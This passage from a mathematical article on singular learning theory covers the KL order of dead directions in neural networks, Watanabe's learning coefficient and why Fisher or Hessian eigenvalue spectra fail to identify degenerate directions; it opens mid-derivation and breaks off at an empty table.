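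$$u^{T} F(w_0 + tu)\,u = k^2\,\mathbb{E}[a_k^2]\,t^{2(k-1)} + \dots = 2k^2 c\,t^{2(k-1)} + \dots$$

Strictly, $F$ averages over the model's predictions at $w_0 + tu$, not over the true distribution, but the difference affects only higher powers of $t$.

The derivation also shows why $F$ at the minimum contains so little information about flatness. At $t = 0$ the score along $u$ is $a_1$, which is zero whenever the order $k$ is 2 or more. The coefficient that sets the order, $a_k$, comes from a higher derivative of the log-probability and enters $F$ only away from $w_0$. On a plot of $\log u^{T}Fu$ against $\log t$, the slope is $2(k-1)$. Measuring that slope in a trained network is harder, partly because the network has to be at the singular point.

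The Hessian of $K$ equals $F$ at a singular minimum, but along a dead direction of finite order the two differ by a fixed factor, however close to the minimum we look. The second derivative of $K$ along the line is $2k(2k-1)\,c\,t^{2(k-1)}$, while the Fisher term is $2k^2c\,t^{2(k-1)}$, and these match only when $k = 1$. For $k = 2$ the constants are $12c$ for the second derivative and $8c$ for the Fisher term, and for $k = 3$ they are $30c$ and $18c$.

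The results so far for $u^{T} F u$ need only the convergence assumption. The other two assumptions are for the smallest eigenvalue, which is never larger than $u^{T} F u$ but can be much smaller if another direction cancels the effect of moving along $u$. For example, for a Gaussian with mean $\theta_1^2 + \theta_2$ and a true mean of zero, moving along $\theta_1$ gives $K = t^4/2$ and $u^{T} F u = 4t^2$, as the theorem predicts for $k = 2$. But $F$ has a zero eigenvalue at every setting of the parameters, because changing $\theta_2$ can always offset a change in $\theta_1$.

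Shirodkar finds a similar failure in a standard statistical model, a mixture of two Gaussians whose means coincide. Pulling the means apart while keeping the overall mean fixed widens the distribution, which to leading order looks the same as raising the variance of both components. If the means, the common variance and the mixing weight are all adjustable, $F$ has four eigenvalues, two of which stay away from zero as the means merge. With mixing weights of 0.35 and 0.65, the other two shrink as the fourth and eighth powers of the separation. The dead direction has $k = 2$, for which the theorem's rate is the second power, and the directional quantity $u^{T} F u$ still shrinks at that rate. Shirodkar notes that symmetry produces such coincidences systematically, so their absence from almost all models is little reassurance. Measuring $F$ along a known direction is a safer way to find the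 order than tracking the smallest eigenvalue.

Shirodkar's papers don't all number the orders in the same way. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* defines $k$ as the order of the first nonzero derivative of $K$, so $k = 2$ in the regular case. But it still gives the rate as $t^{2(k-1)}$, which is correct when $k$ is defined so that $K$ grows as $t^{2k}$. If $K$ grows as $t^4$, for example, the paper's definition gives $k = 4$ and a rate of $t^6$, while the actual rate is $t^2$. The papers also use "tangent" and "crossing" inconsistently, but this doesn't affect $k$, which depends only on $K$ along the line.

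### Orders of common singularities

For a network with Gaussian outputs of variance 1, $K$ is half the mean squared change in the output. If the output changes as $t^j$, then $K$ grows as $t^{2j}$. The KL order is therefore $j$, the lowest power of $t$ in the output change, which we can usually find with a line or two of algebra.

Consider first a dead unit, which contributes $v\,\varphi(w \cdot x)$ to the output with $v = 0$ and $w = 0$. Moving only $v$ or only $w$ leaves the contribution at zero, so these are symmetry directions. If we move both, to $t v_0$ and $t w_0$, the contribution becomes

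$$t\,v_0\,\varphi(t\,w_0 \cdot x).$$

With ReLU, $\varphi(tz) = t\varphi(z)$ for positive $t$, so the output grows as $t^2$ and $k = 2$. GELU is close to $z/2$ near zero, so it also gives $k = 2$. Squared ReLU contributes a factor of $t^2$ instead of $t$, which gives $k = 3$. In general, the order $k$ is one more than the lowest power of $z$ in the activation near zero. A sigmoid unit has $k = 1$ in this direction because its output at zero is $\tfrac12$, so the network's output changes as soon as $v$ does.

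In a chain of linear layers with one weight each, the output is $w_1 w_2 \cdots w_L\,x$. If all the weights are zero and we move each one by $t$, the output grows as $t^L$, so the order $k$ equals the depth $L$. In a five-layer chain with $\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 1$, moving every weight from zero to 0.1 raises $K$ by only $5 \times 10^{-11}$. If only two of the five weights are zero, moving those two gives $k = 2$.

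Duplicated units also have order 2, for a different reason. Suppose that two units have the same incoming weights $w$ and the same outgoing weight $v$, and move their incoming weights apart, to $w + ta$ and $w - ta$. The first-order changes cancel, leaving

$$v\,\varphi\big((w+ta)\cdot x\big) + v\,\varphi\big((w-ta)\cdot x\big) = 2v\,\varphi(w\cdot x) + v\,t^2\,\varphi''(w \cdot x)\,(a\cdot x)^2 + \dots$$

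For duplicated units, the order depends on the curvature of the activation at $w \cdot x$, not on its behaviour near zero, so Shirodkar finds order 2 for both GELU and squared ReLU in *Measuring Dead Directions*.

Ordinary ReLU has no curvature except at its kink, so separating two duplicated ReLU units by $t$ changes the output only on inputs where $w \cdot x$ is within about $t$ of zero. These inputs make up a fraction of the data proportional to $t$, and on them the squared change is proportional to $t^2$. $K$ therefore grows as $t^3$, between the $t^2$ of the regular case and the $t^4$ of $k = 2$, and the direction has no integer order. The argument that the power must be even doesn't apply here because it assumes a smooth model.

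### Flatness as volume

The KL order describes one line through weight space. Watanabe's learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes the whole neighbourhood of the optimal weights, by how fast the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as we tighten the tolerance. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of weights with $K < \varepsilon$. In a regular model with $d$ weights, these weights fill an ellipsoid whose every radius is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $V$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$. Watanabe showed that in general, for small $\varepsilon$,

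$$V(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive rational number and $m$, the multiplicity, is a positive integer. A regular model has $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$. A smaller $\lambda$ means that more weights are nearly optimal at any small tolerance. Lau and colleagues interpret $\lambda$ as a number of bits: when $m = 1$, halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, so specifying the weights to the new tolerance takes $\lambda$ more bits. They get the local learning coefficient by restricting the volume to a small ball around one minimum.

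With a single weight and $K = c\,t^{2k}$, the region where $K < \varepsilon$ is an interval with length proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/(2k)}$. So $\lambda = 1/(2k)$, which is $\tfrac12$ for a regular weight, $\tfrac14$ for order 2 and $\tfrac16$ for order 3. If $K$ is a sum of terms in separate coordinates, their contributions to $\lambda$ add. For $K = \theta_1^4 + \theta_2^2$, the example in *Dead Directions*, the total is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac34$, compared with 1 for a regular model with two weights. A coordinate that $K$ doesn't depend on adds nothing. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026) writes the sum for one dead direction as $\lambda = 1/(2k) + m/2$, where $m$ is the number of quadratic directions, not the multiplicity.

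*Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) equivalently defines $\lambda$ as the largest number such that $K^{-s}$ has a finite integral near the optimal weights for every $s < \lambda$. For $K = t^{2k}$, the integral of $t^{-2ks}$ near zero is finite exactly when $s < 1/(2k)$, so $\lambda = 1/(2k)$, which matches the value from the volume calculation.

The volume matters in Bayesian statistics because a Bayesian model averages over its weights. Let $Z_n$ be the probability that the model assigns to $n$ training examples after averaging over a prior distribution of weights. Its negative logarithm, the free energy, scores the model as a whole, and lower is better. Under Watanabe's conditions,

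$$-\ln Z_n = n L_n(w_0) + \lambda \ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n + O_p(1),$$

where $L_n(w_0)$ is the average loss on the examples at the optimal weights and the last term stays bounded as $n$ grows. The $\lambda$ and $m$ terms follow roughly from the volume. With $n$ examples, weights with $K$ below about $1/n$ fit almost as well as the optimum. They take up a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}(\ln n)^{m-1}$, and minus the logarithm of this volume is the penalty in the formula.

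The widely used Bayesian information criterion sets the penalty to $(d/2)\ln n$, which is right only for regular models. With the correct penalty, a more degenerate solution can score better than one that fits slightly better. With a million examples, $\ln n$ is about 13.8, so a $\lambda$ that is lower by 10 offsets a loss that is higher by about 0.00014 per example. $\lambda$ also determines how quickly the error of Bayesian predictions falls with more data. These results are about Bayesian averaging, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that $\lambda$ plays a similar role for networks trained by SGD.

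The coefficient $\lambda$ measures how precisely a particular model's weights must be set to produce a function, so a low $\lambda$ doesn't mean the function is simple in any absolute sense. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight, $w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$, in which $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. Near $w = 1$ the model is regular, so $f_1$ has $\lambda = \tfrac12$. Near $w = 0$, $K$ grows as $w^{16}$, so the lookup table has $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{16}$.

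### Resolving the singularity

When $K$ isn't a sum of separate terms, its volume can be hard to calculate. Hironaka's change of coordinates makes the calculation possible in principle. In the new coordinates $u_1, \dots, u_d$,

$$K = u_1^{2k_1} \cdots u_d^{2k_d}, \qquad dw = b(u)\,\lvert u_1^{h_1} \cdots u_d^{h_d}\rvert\,du,$$

with $b(u)$ positive. The exponents $h_j$ record how much the change of coordinates compresses volume.

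If only $u_1$ appears in $K$, then $K < \varepsilon$ means $|u_1| < \varepsilon^{1/(2k_1)}$. Integrating $|u_1|^{h_1}$ over that interval gives a volume proportional to $\varepsilon^{(h_1+1)/(2k_1)}$. With several coordinates, $K$ is small whenever any one of them is small enough, and the smallest exponent gives the largest volume. Therefore

$$\lambda = \min_j \frac{h_j + 1}{2k_j},$$

and $m$ is the number of coordinates that attain the minimum. If covering the optimal weights takes several sets of coordinates, $\lambda$ is the smallest value found in any of them, and $m$ is the largest number of ties at that value in one set.

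For example, $K = a^2 + b^2$ is regular but isn't a product. Setting $a = u$ and $b = uv$ turns it into $u^2(1 + v^2)$, and the area element becomes $|u|\,du\,dv$. This gives $k_1 = 1$ and $h_1 = 1$, so $\lambda = 2/2 = 1$, which equals $d/2$, as expected for a regular model. Leaving out $h_1$ would have given $\tfrac12$. The exponents $k_j$ belong to the new coordinates and need not equal the KL order along any straight line in weight space.

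### Which values of λ are known?

Exact values of $\lambda$ are known for only a few kinds of network. Aoyagi (2025, *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*) explains that the singularities of learning models are usually not isolated and that standard shortcuts based on the exponents in $K$ fail for them. Algebraic geometers have also mostly studied the corresponding quantity over the complex numbers, where it behaves differently.

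Aoyagi and Watanabe solved the case of reduced-rank regression in 2005. The model is a linear network with two layers, $y = W_2 W_1 x$ plus noise. Let the input, hidden and output layers have widths $D_0$, $D_1$ and $D_2$, and let the true matrix have rank $r$. If none of the spare widths $D_j - r$ is larger than the other two combined, the answer is

$$\lambda = \tfrac18\left[\,2(D_1 + r)(D_0 + D_2) - (D_0 - D_2)^2 - (D_1 + r)^2\,\right],$$

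plus $\tfrac18$ if $D_0 + D_1 + D_2 + r$ is odd. In the odd case $m = 2$, and otherwise $m = 1$.

The earlier network has ten inputs, five hidden units, ten outputs and a target of rank 2. A regular model with the same number of weights, 100, would have $\lambda = 50$. For this network the formula gives $\lambda = 29$, attained at the most degenerate solutions, which have 64 dead directions. The other 36 directions are regular and contribute $36/2 = 18$, so the 64 dead directions together contribute 11.

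At the solutions with 40 dead directions, where $W_1$ keeps rank 5, all 40 run along the set of optimal weights and contribute nothing to $\lambda$. The remaining 60 directions give $\lambda = 30$. So having 24 more dead directions lowers $\lambda$ by only 1. Counting the zero eigenvalues of $F$ is a poor way to estimate complexity, even when the count is exact.

Aoyagi extended the result to linear networks of any depth in 2024. Suppose that all layers have width $D$, the true matrix is zero, and the number of layers $L$ divides $D$. The general formula then reduces to

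$$\lambda = \frac{D^2 (L+1)}{4L}.$$

For width 10, a single layer has 100 weights and $\lambda = 50$. Two layers have 200 weights and $\lambda = 37.5$, and ten layers have 1,000 weights and $\lambda = 27.5$. Adding layers therefore adds weights but makes the model less complex in Watanabe's sense. Lau and colleagues plot Aoyagi's values for random linear networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers, and $\lambda$ again falls with depth.

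Once the hidden layers are wide enough, $\lambda$ equals half the number of entries in the overall matrix and no longer depends on the hidden widths or the rank of the target. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026) tests this case on a network with three matrices, 20 inputs and outputs, and hidden layers of width 128. The network has 21,504 weights, but $\lambda = 200$. For a million examples, the classical penalty $(d/2)\ln n$ would be about 148,500, while the correct penalty, $\lambda \ln n$, is about 2,760.

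For nonlinear networks, most of what is available is upper bounds. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, studies networks with one hidden layer that has more units than the true function needs. If the spare units are all dead, his bound on their contribution to $2\lambda$ works like a shopping problem:

- The budget is the number of incoming weights of the spare units.
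- The most items one may buy is the number of their outgoing weights.
- The prices are the orders of the activation's nonzero derivatives at zero. For tanh, these are 1, 3, 5 and so on.
- The stock at each price is the number of outputs times the number of distinct products of inputs of that degree.

The bound is set by the largest number of items, counting fractions, that fit within the capacity. With one input, one output and nine spare tanh units, the capacity is 9 and there is one item of each size. The items of sizes 1, 3 and 5 fill it, so the nine units add at most $\tfrac32$ to $\lambda$. In a regular model, their 18 weights would add 9.

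Kurumadani also considers spare units that copy the incoming weights of an active unit. With one input and one output, a single dead tanh unit adds $\tfrac12$ to the bound, while a single copy adds $\tfrac14$. Copies give the smaller bound for up to eight spare units, the two bounds are equal at nine, and dead units give the smaller bound after that. For one input, the smaller of the two bounds matches an exact value that Aoyagi found for tanh.

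With more inputs, the bound can be loose. For example, if the activation is linear, the target is zero, and all layers have width 10, the bound is 50 while the exact value is 37.5. The theorem requires an activation with a convergent power series, which excludes ReLU. It has no counterpart yet for deeper nonlinear networks. Kurumadani credits Aoyagi's 2025 paper with a separate result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

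### Does a direction of order $k$ contribute $1/(2k)$ to λ?

In general, we can't find $\lambda$ by measuring the order $k$ of each dead direction and adding up the values of $1/(2k)$, even though the single-weight calculation suggests this method. The two-weight network with a true product of zero is a counterexample. There $K = \tfrac12 a^2b^2$, the diagonal through the origin has order 2, and the learning coefficient restricted to that line is $\tfrac14$.

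To find the full value, let the weights range over the square from $-1$ to $1$ and calculate the area where $|ab| < s$. In the quadrant where both weights are positive, $b$ can take any value up to 1 when $a < s$, and any value up to $s/a$ otherwise. The four quadrants are alike, so the area is

$$4\left(s + \int_s^1 \frac{s}{a}\,da\right) = 4s\left(1 + \ln \tfrac{1}{s}\right).$$

The condition $K < \varepsilon$ corresponds to $s = \sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. The area therefore shrinks as $\varepsilon^{1/2}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and $m = 2$. The min formula gives the same answer, because $K$ is already a product with $k_1 = k_2 = 1$ and $h_1 = h_2 = 0$.

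Reducing $s$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the tolerance 10,000 times tighter. The area falls by a factor of about 55, from 0.224 to 0.0041, while the length of the diagonal within tolerance falls by a factor of only 10. Most of the area lies in long strips beside the two axes, and $K$ is quadratic across those strips everywhere except at the origin. The strips give $\lambda = \tfrac12$, and their crossing adds the logarithm. Measured by $\lambda$, the origin is no more degenerate than any other optimal point, even though $F$ vanishes completely there.

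The same thing happens in several of the structures whose orders are easy to derive. With one input and one output, and each structure taken by itself, the values are:

| Structure | KL order $k$ | $1/(2k)$ | Contribution of its dead directions to $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead unit with ReLU, GELU or tanh | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Dead unit with squared ReLU | 3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Linear chain of depth $L \geq 2$, all weights zero | $L$ | $1/(2L)$ | 1/2 |
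| Two duplicated tanh units, both active | 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Near zero, a dead unit's contribution to the output is proportional to $vw$, so the unit behaves like the product $ab$. In the linear chain, the order rises with depth and the multiplicity grows to $m = L$, but $\lambda$ stays at $\tfrac12$. For duplicated units, $1/(2k)$ is right. Shifting outgoing weight from one unit to the other is an exact symmetry, and separating the units has order 2 at every point along that symmetry as long as both stay active. A dead unit and a duplicated pair thus have the same KL order but contribute different amounts to $\lambda$.

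Shirodkar recognizes the problem in *Dead Directions*. His rule for converting a rate into a learning coefficient applies to a slice through weight space at right angles to the set of optimal weights. He gives an example that satisfies all of the rule's assumptions, a pair of Gaussians with means $ua$ and $u^3$, for which

$$K = \tfrac12\left(u^2a^2 + u^6\right).$$

At the origin, the direction $u$ has order 3, so the slice value is $\tfrac16$. The full coefficient is $\lambda = \tfrac12$ with $m = 2$, because $u$ has order 1 at every other point of the optimal set $u = 0$. According to Shirodkar, the slice value carries over to the full model if the order stays constant along the set and $K$ splits into separate terms.

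*Measuring Dead Directions* is less careful and describes $1/(2k)$ as what a direction contributes to the model's complexity. The table shows that this is wrong for the paper's main example, the dead unit. Shirodkar's rule for combining directions adds the values for independent ones and takes the smallest where sets of optimal weights cross. For a dead unit with one input, the rule gives the correct $\tfrac12$ if we apply it to the orders across the sets $v = 0$ and $w = 0$, which are both 1. But his scan moves both weights at once and finds order 2. Turning such measurements into $\lambda$ therefore requires knowing how the sets of optimal weights fit together near the minimum, which nobody can work out for a large network. The usual alternative is to estimate $\lambda$ by sampling nearby weights.

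The paper also describes symmetry directions as adding to the multiplicity, but they don't add to Watanabe's $m$. If $K = a^2$ and a second weight $b$ has no effect, the area where $K < \varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ with no logarithmic factor, so $m = 1$ however many such weights there are.

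## What do the eigenvalues of the whole Fisher matrix show?

The most direct way to look for dead directions in a trained network is to compute the eigenvalues of its Fisher matrix $F$ and call every eigenvector with a near-zero eigenvalue dead. The number of nonzero eigenvalues is the rank of $F$. Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, call this rank the local dimensionality, because it is the number of independent ways a small change in the weights can alter the predictions. In the two-weight network $y = abx + \varepsilon$, the rank is 1 everywhere except at the origin, where it is 0. For a large network, the eigenvalues take a lot of computation to find, and the smallest ones are hard to interpret.

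### Hessian, Gauss–Newton matrix and Fisher matrix

Many published spectra belong to the Hessian $H$ of the loss instead of $F$. The split of the Hessian that holds for squared error extends to other losses:

$$H = \mathbb{E}\left[J^{T} C J\right] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j r_j\, \nabla_w^2 f_j\Big].$$

Here $f_j$ is the network's $j$-th output (a logit, for a classifier), and $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The residual $r_j$ and the matrix $C$ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The first part, $\mathbb{E}[J^T C J]$, is the Gauss–Newton matrix. The matrix $C$ is the identity for squared error and $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^T$ for a softmax classifier with predicted probabilities $p$.

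Neither version of $C$ depends on the labels, and Sun and Nielsen derive the same expression, $\mathbb{E}[J^T C J]$, for $F$. With these two losses, the Gauss–Newton matrix and the Fisher matrix are therefore equal at all weights, however bad the fit. The Hessian equals them only where its residual part averages to zero, as it does at a perfect fit.

In the two-weight network, a small misfit changes the Hessian's eigenvalues but not those of $F$. At $(1,1)$ the eigenvalues of $F$ are 0 and 2, whatever the true product is. If the true product is 1.1, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0.1 and 1.9. If it is 0.9, they are $-0.1$ and 2.1. The direction $(1,-1)$ is dead in both cases, but the Hessian has slight positive curvature along it in the first case and slight negative curvature in the second. For a network that doesn't fit its data exactly, $F$ or the Gauss–Newton matrix is therefore better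 than the Hessian for finding dead directions.

The name "empirical Fisher" is used for three different matrices. Kunstner and colleagues use it for the average outer product of gradients computed with the training labels. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, use it for the true Fisher averaged over a finite set of inputs, which needs no labels. Sun and Nielsen use it for the Hessian of the training loss. Only the matrix that needs no labels always approaches $F$ as the sample grows. If the model doesn't match the true distribution, the other two can differ from $F$ however large the sample is.

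### How to compute a spectrum, and what it costs

For a network with a million weights, $F$ has $10^{12}$ entries, which take up 4 terabytes in single precision. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), the computation needed for a full eigendecomposition grows as the cube of the number of weights, while the computation needed to estimate the density of eigenvalues grows only linearly.

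The methods that need less computation never form the Fisher matrix, only its product with a vector $v$. They compute this product as $J^T(C(Jv))$, which takes a few passes through the network per example. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) approximates the Hessian's product with $v$ by subtracting the gradient at $w - \epsilon v$ from the gradient at $w + \epsilon v$ and dividing by $2\epsilon$, so each product takes two gradient evaluations.

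With few examples, we can compute the eigenvalues of $F$ exactly. We write $F = RR^T$, where $R$ has one column for each pair of example and output. The much smaller matrix $R^T R$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues, and all other eigenvalues of $F$ are zero. With 1,000 examples and 10 outputs, the small matrix is 10,000 by 10,000 and takes up 400 megabytes. Karakida and colleagues used this method in their experiments.

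For larger samples, the standard tool is the Lanczos algorithm. It starts with a random unit vector and multiplies it by the matrix. It then subtracts the components along all earlier vectors, normalizes what remains, and repeats the process with the new vector. After $m$ steps it has $m$ orthogonal vectors, and projecting the large matrix onto them gives an $m \times m$ matrix that is easy to diagonalize. Each eigenvalue of the small matrix represents a group of eigenvalues of the large one and has a weight that estimates the group's size, so the algorithm gives a density of eigenvalues rather than a complete list.

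The algorithm's estimates converge first at the extremes of the spectrum and last near zero. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that $m$ steps resolve eigenvalues down to about $1/m^2$ of the largest. Rounding errors make the vectors lose orthogonality, and the algorithm then finds duplicates of the same eigenvalues, called "ghosts". Meterez and colleagues saw accuracy drop after about 100 steps unless they stored every vector and repeatedly corrected it against the others. Storing the vectors for 1,200 steps on a model with 168 million weights took about 750 gigabytes of memory, spread over 16 GPUs.

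Studies of the largest models have used far fewer steps. *HessFormer* (2025) presents the Hessian spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from only 10 steps, because ghost eigenvalues prevented a longer run. Granziol and Juarev also used 10 steps for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. By the rule of thumb, 10 steps resolve nothing smaller than a hundredth of the largest eigenvalue, so these spectra contain no information about dead directions.

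Another method skips the eigenvalues and projects a vector onto the null space of $F$, the set of vectors that $F$ maps to zero:

$$v_0 = v - R\,(R^T R)^{+} R^T v,$$

where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts only the nonzero eigenvalues. For a million weights, 1,000 examples and 10 outputs, storing $R$ takes 40 gigabytes. An iterative solver avoids the storage but needs more steps the more widely the eigenvalues spread. Projection is a good check on a candidate direction, since a dead direction keeps its full length. It is much less useful for finding candidates. If 99% of the dimensions are null, a random vector keeps about 99% of its squared length and comes back almost unchanged, as a mixture of all the null directions at once.

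Splitting the matrix into one block per layer takes far less computation, but it can erase dead directions. At $(1,1)$ in the two-weight network, each layer's block is the single number 1, so the split matrix is the identity and has no dead direction. Granziol and Juarev found that dropping the terms between layers in a Qwen language model with 0.6 billion parameters caused an average error of 94% in Hessian–vector products.

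### Random networks, language models and sloppy models

Karakida and colleagues worked out how the Fisher eigenvalues of a fully connected network with random weights depend on its width $M$. The number of weights grows as $M^2$, while the sum of all eigenvalues grows only as $M$, so the mean eigenvalue shrinks as $1/M$. The largest eigenvalue grows as $M$. These predictions agreed well with experiments on three-layer networks across 100 random initializations.

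The large eigenvalues arise because an output's gradients on different inputs share a component, which adds up over the data. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019) extends the analysis to softmax classifiers and finds one such outlier per class. *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks*, also by Karakida, Akaho and Amari, shows that subtracting each output's average over the data removes the outliers if the number of examples grows with the width. Applying batch normalization only in the hidden layers doesn't remove them.

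A small mean does not show that any eigenvalue is exactly zero, though these results are often summarized as "most eigenvalues are close to zero". The theory also describes random weights, not trained ones. The softmax experiments used 100 examples and 10 classes, so at most 900 of about two million eigenvalues could have been nonzero, whatever the network's structure.

The most detailed spectra for trained language models come from Meterez and colleagues. They trained a transformer on 3 billion tokens of web text and computed both the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix, which for this loss is $F$, at several points in training. With small and medium batches, the spectrum has a head of roughly 8,000 large eigenvalues, about the size of the vocabulary, and their eigenvectors lie mostly in the output layer. The remaining eigenvalues form a long tail, in which the $i$-th eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton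 matrix is roughly proportional to $1/i$. The tail had the same shape at all batch sizes, and its eigenvectors were spread over the layers roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each.

The resolved part of the tail shows no gap that would separate live directions from dead ones. Exact zeros must exist further down. If the model's 16 heads per layer have the usual 64 dimensions each, the changes of basis between value and output matrices alone account for

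$$12 \cdot 16 \cdot 64^2 = 786{,}432$$

of them. But 1,200 Lanczos steps resolve eigenvalues only down to about one 1.4-millionth of the largest. The comparison of tails stops at around the ten-millionth eigenvalue, with more than 150 million still to come.

A smooth decline like this is also typical of regular but sloppy models. Shirodkar cites Transtrum and co-authors, who found that the eigenvalues of such models spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A simple example is regression with a 10-coefficient polynomial, inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and Gaussian noise of variance 1. The entry of $F$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is then $1/(i+j-1)$. The model is regular, with no dead directions, and its learning coefficient is exactly 5. Yet the eigenvalues fall from 1.75 to about $10^{-13}$, each between 5 and about 200 times smaller than the one before.

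In practice, the flattest direction of this polynomial can't be distinguished from a dead one. A step of length 1 along it raises $K$ by about $5 \times 10^{-14}$, so detecting it would take on the order of $10^{13}$ examples. The distinction between sloppy and dead directions matters more for the theory of $\lambda$, which concerns the limit of unlimited data, than for any realistic sample.

### Why a small eigenvalue doesn't identify a dead direction

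A finite sample forces many eigenvalues to be zero. With $m$ classes, each example adds at most $m-1$ to the rank of $F$, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. For a network with a million parameters, 1,000 examples and 10 classes give at most 9,000 nonzero eigenvalues, so at least 991,000 are zero regardless of what the network has learned. If we sample one label per example from the model's predictions instead of summing over all classes, at most 1,000 eigenvalues can be nonzero.

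Sun and Nielsen point out that this limit holds however wide or deep the network is. It therefore comes from the sample and isn't evidence that the network is simple. Reaching full rank here would take at least 111,112 examples. The limit is much less restrictive for models with large vocabularies. Meterez and colleagues used 10 million tokens, with about 8,000 possible next tokens each, which allows far more nonzero eigenvalues than the model has weights. Their spectrum did not change significantly when they used 100 million tokens.

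If a direction $u$ has $u^T F u = 0$ over the whole data distribution, it also gives zero on every sample from that distribution. A sample can give zero for other directions too, so we can test a candidate $u$ by computing $u^T F u$ on fresh examples. If the zero came only from the original sample, the new value will usually be positive.

The cut-off between "small" and "zero" is also arbitrary. Sun and Nielsen define the $\varepsilon$-rank as the number of eigenvalues of at least $\varepsilon$, and note that, unlike the true rank, it depends on how we parameterize the network. In the two-weight network, the points $(1,1)$ and $(2,\tfrac12)$ give the same predictions, but their nonzero eigenvalues are 2 and 4.25. With a cut-off of 3, the $\varepsilon$-rank is 0 at the first point and 1 at the second. In a tail that falls as $1/i$, lowering the cut-off tenfold raises the count tenfold, so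 the tail has no natural cut-off.

Rescaling the weights can move a nearly dead unit from the bottom of the spectrum to the top. Meterez and colleagues also computed the Hessian in coordinates rescaled by the Adam optimizer, which divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size. With large batches, this Hessian had extreme positive and negative eigenvalues, almost entirely in the layers that feed the hidden units of the transformer's feedforward blocks. They suspect that the cause is nearly dead neurons, whose gradients are so small that dividing by them makes the rescaled curvature extremely large.

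Numerical precision limits how low any cut-off can be set. Granziol and Juarev give typical errors in their Hessian–vector products of about $10^{-5}$ in single precision and $10^{-2}$ in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. If the step $\epsilon$ is too small, the two gradients are nearly equal and rounding error dominates their difference. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, the computed spectrum of a 160-million-parameter model looked like that of a random matrix.

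With the empirical Fisher, every eigenvalue shrinks as the fit improves, because each example's gradient is proportional to its residual. Suppose the residuals in the two-weight network have a mean square of $10^{-4}$ and are independent of the inputs. The eigenvalue of 2 at $(1,1)$ then becomes 0.0002, so a cut-off of 0.001 would class its direction as degenerate, along with the symmetry direction. If every residual is zero, the whole matrix is zero. Sampling the labels from the model's own predictions avoids this for squared error, because $F$ then does not depend on the residuals.

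For classifiers, even the true Fisher shrinks as predictions become certain. With two classes, the nonzero eigenvalue of $C$ is $2p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.002 at $p = 0.999$. In the 2019 experiments by Karakida and colleagues, the largest eigenvalue of the softmax Fisher approached zero during training, while the largest eigenvalue of the matrix without the softmax stayed constant. Dividing the eigenvalues by the largest one corrects for this shrinkage only if all predictions become certain at the same rate. Otherwise the uncertain examples dominate $F$, and a direction that affects only confidently classified examples looks degenerate.

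The most fundamental difficulty is that symmetry directions fill the bottom of the spectrum. Suppose that the true product in the two-weight network is zero, and that training has ended near the origin, at $(t,t)$. There

$$F = t^2\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0 and $2t^2$. The zero belongs to $(1,-1)$, which is tangent to the curve of weights with the same product and is therefore a symmetry direction. The diagonal $(1,1)$, the dead direction of order 2 that leaves the set of optimal weights at the origin, has the larger eigenvalue. Searching for the smallest eigenvalue gives the wrong direction at every $t > 0$. At the origin itself, both eigenvalues are zero and any pair of perpendicular vectors is a valid set of eigenvectors.

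In *Measuring Dead Directions*, Shirodkar argues that the smallest eigenvalues of the whole Fisher matrix don't single out the directions of finite order. In a deep linear network with $L$ layers of width $d$, about $(L-1)d^2$ symmetry directions have zero eigenvalues, and estimating the matrix from a small sample adds more zeros. A direction of finite order has a larger eigenvalue than all of these as soon as the weights are slightly off the singular point. Shirodkar therefore builds candidate directions from the activations and gradients of individual layers instead of searching the spectrum. We could also remove the symmetry directions first and search what remains, but we can only remove the symmetries we know about, and no complete list exists for transformers.

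Even without symmetries, the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are arbitrary mixtures, and the order along a mixture doesn't reveal its flatter component. If $K = \theta_1^4 + \theta_2^6$, the two axes have orders 2 and 3. At a distance $t$ along the diagonal, the leading term of $K$ is $t^4/4$, so the order there is 2. Almost every vector in this null space has order 2, so an eigensolver would return the direction of order 3 only by chance.

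### What an exact rank says about complexity

Even the exact matrix $F$ at a perfect fit, free of sampling and rounding errors, cannot grade the flatness of its null directions. The following three functions of two weights all give $F$ the eigenvalues 0 and 1:

| $K$ | Order of the $\theta_1$ direction | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
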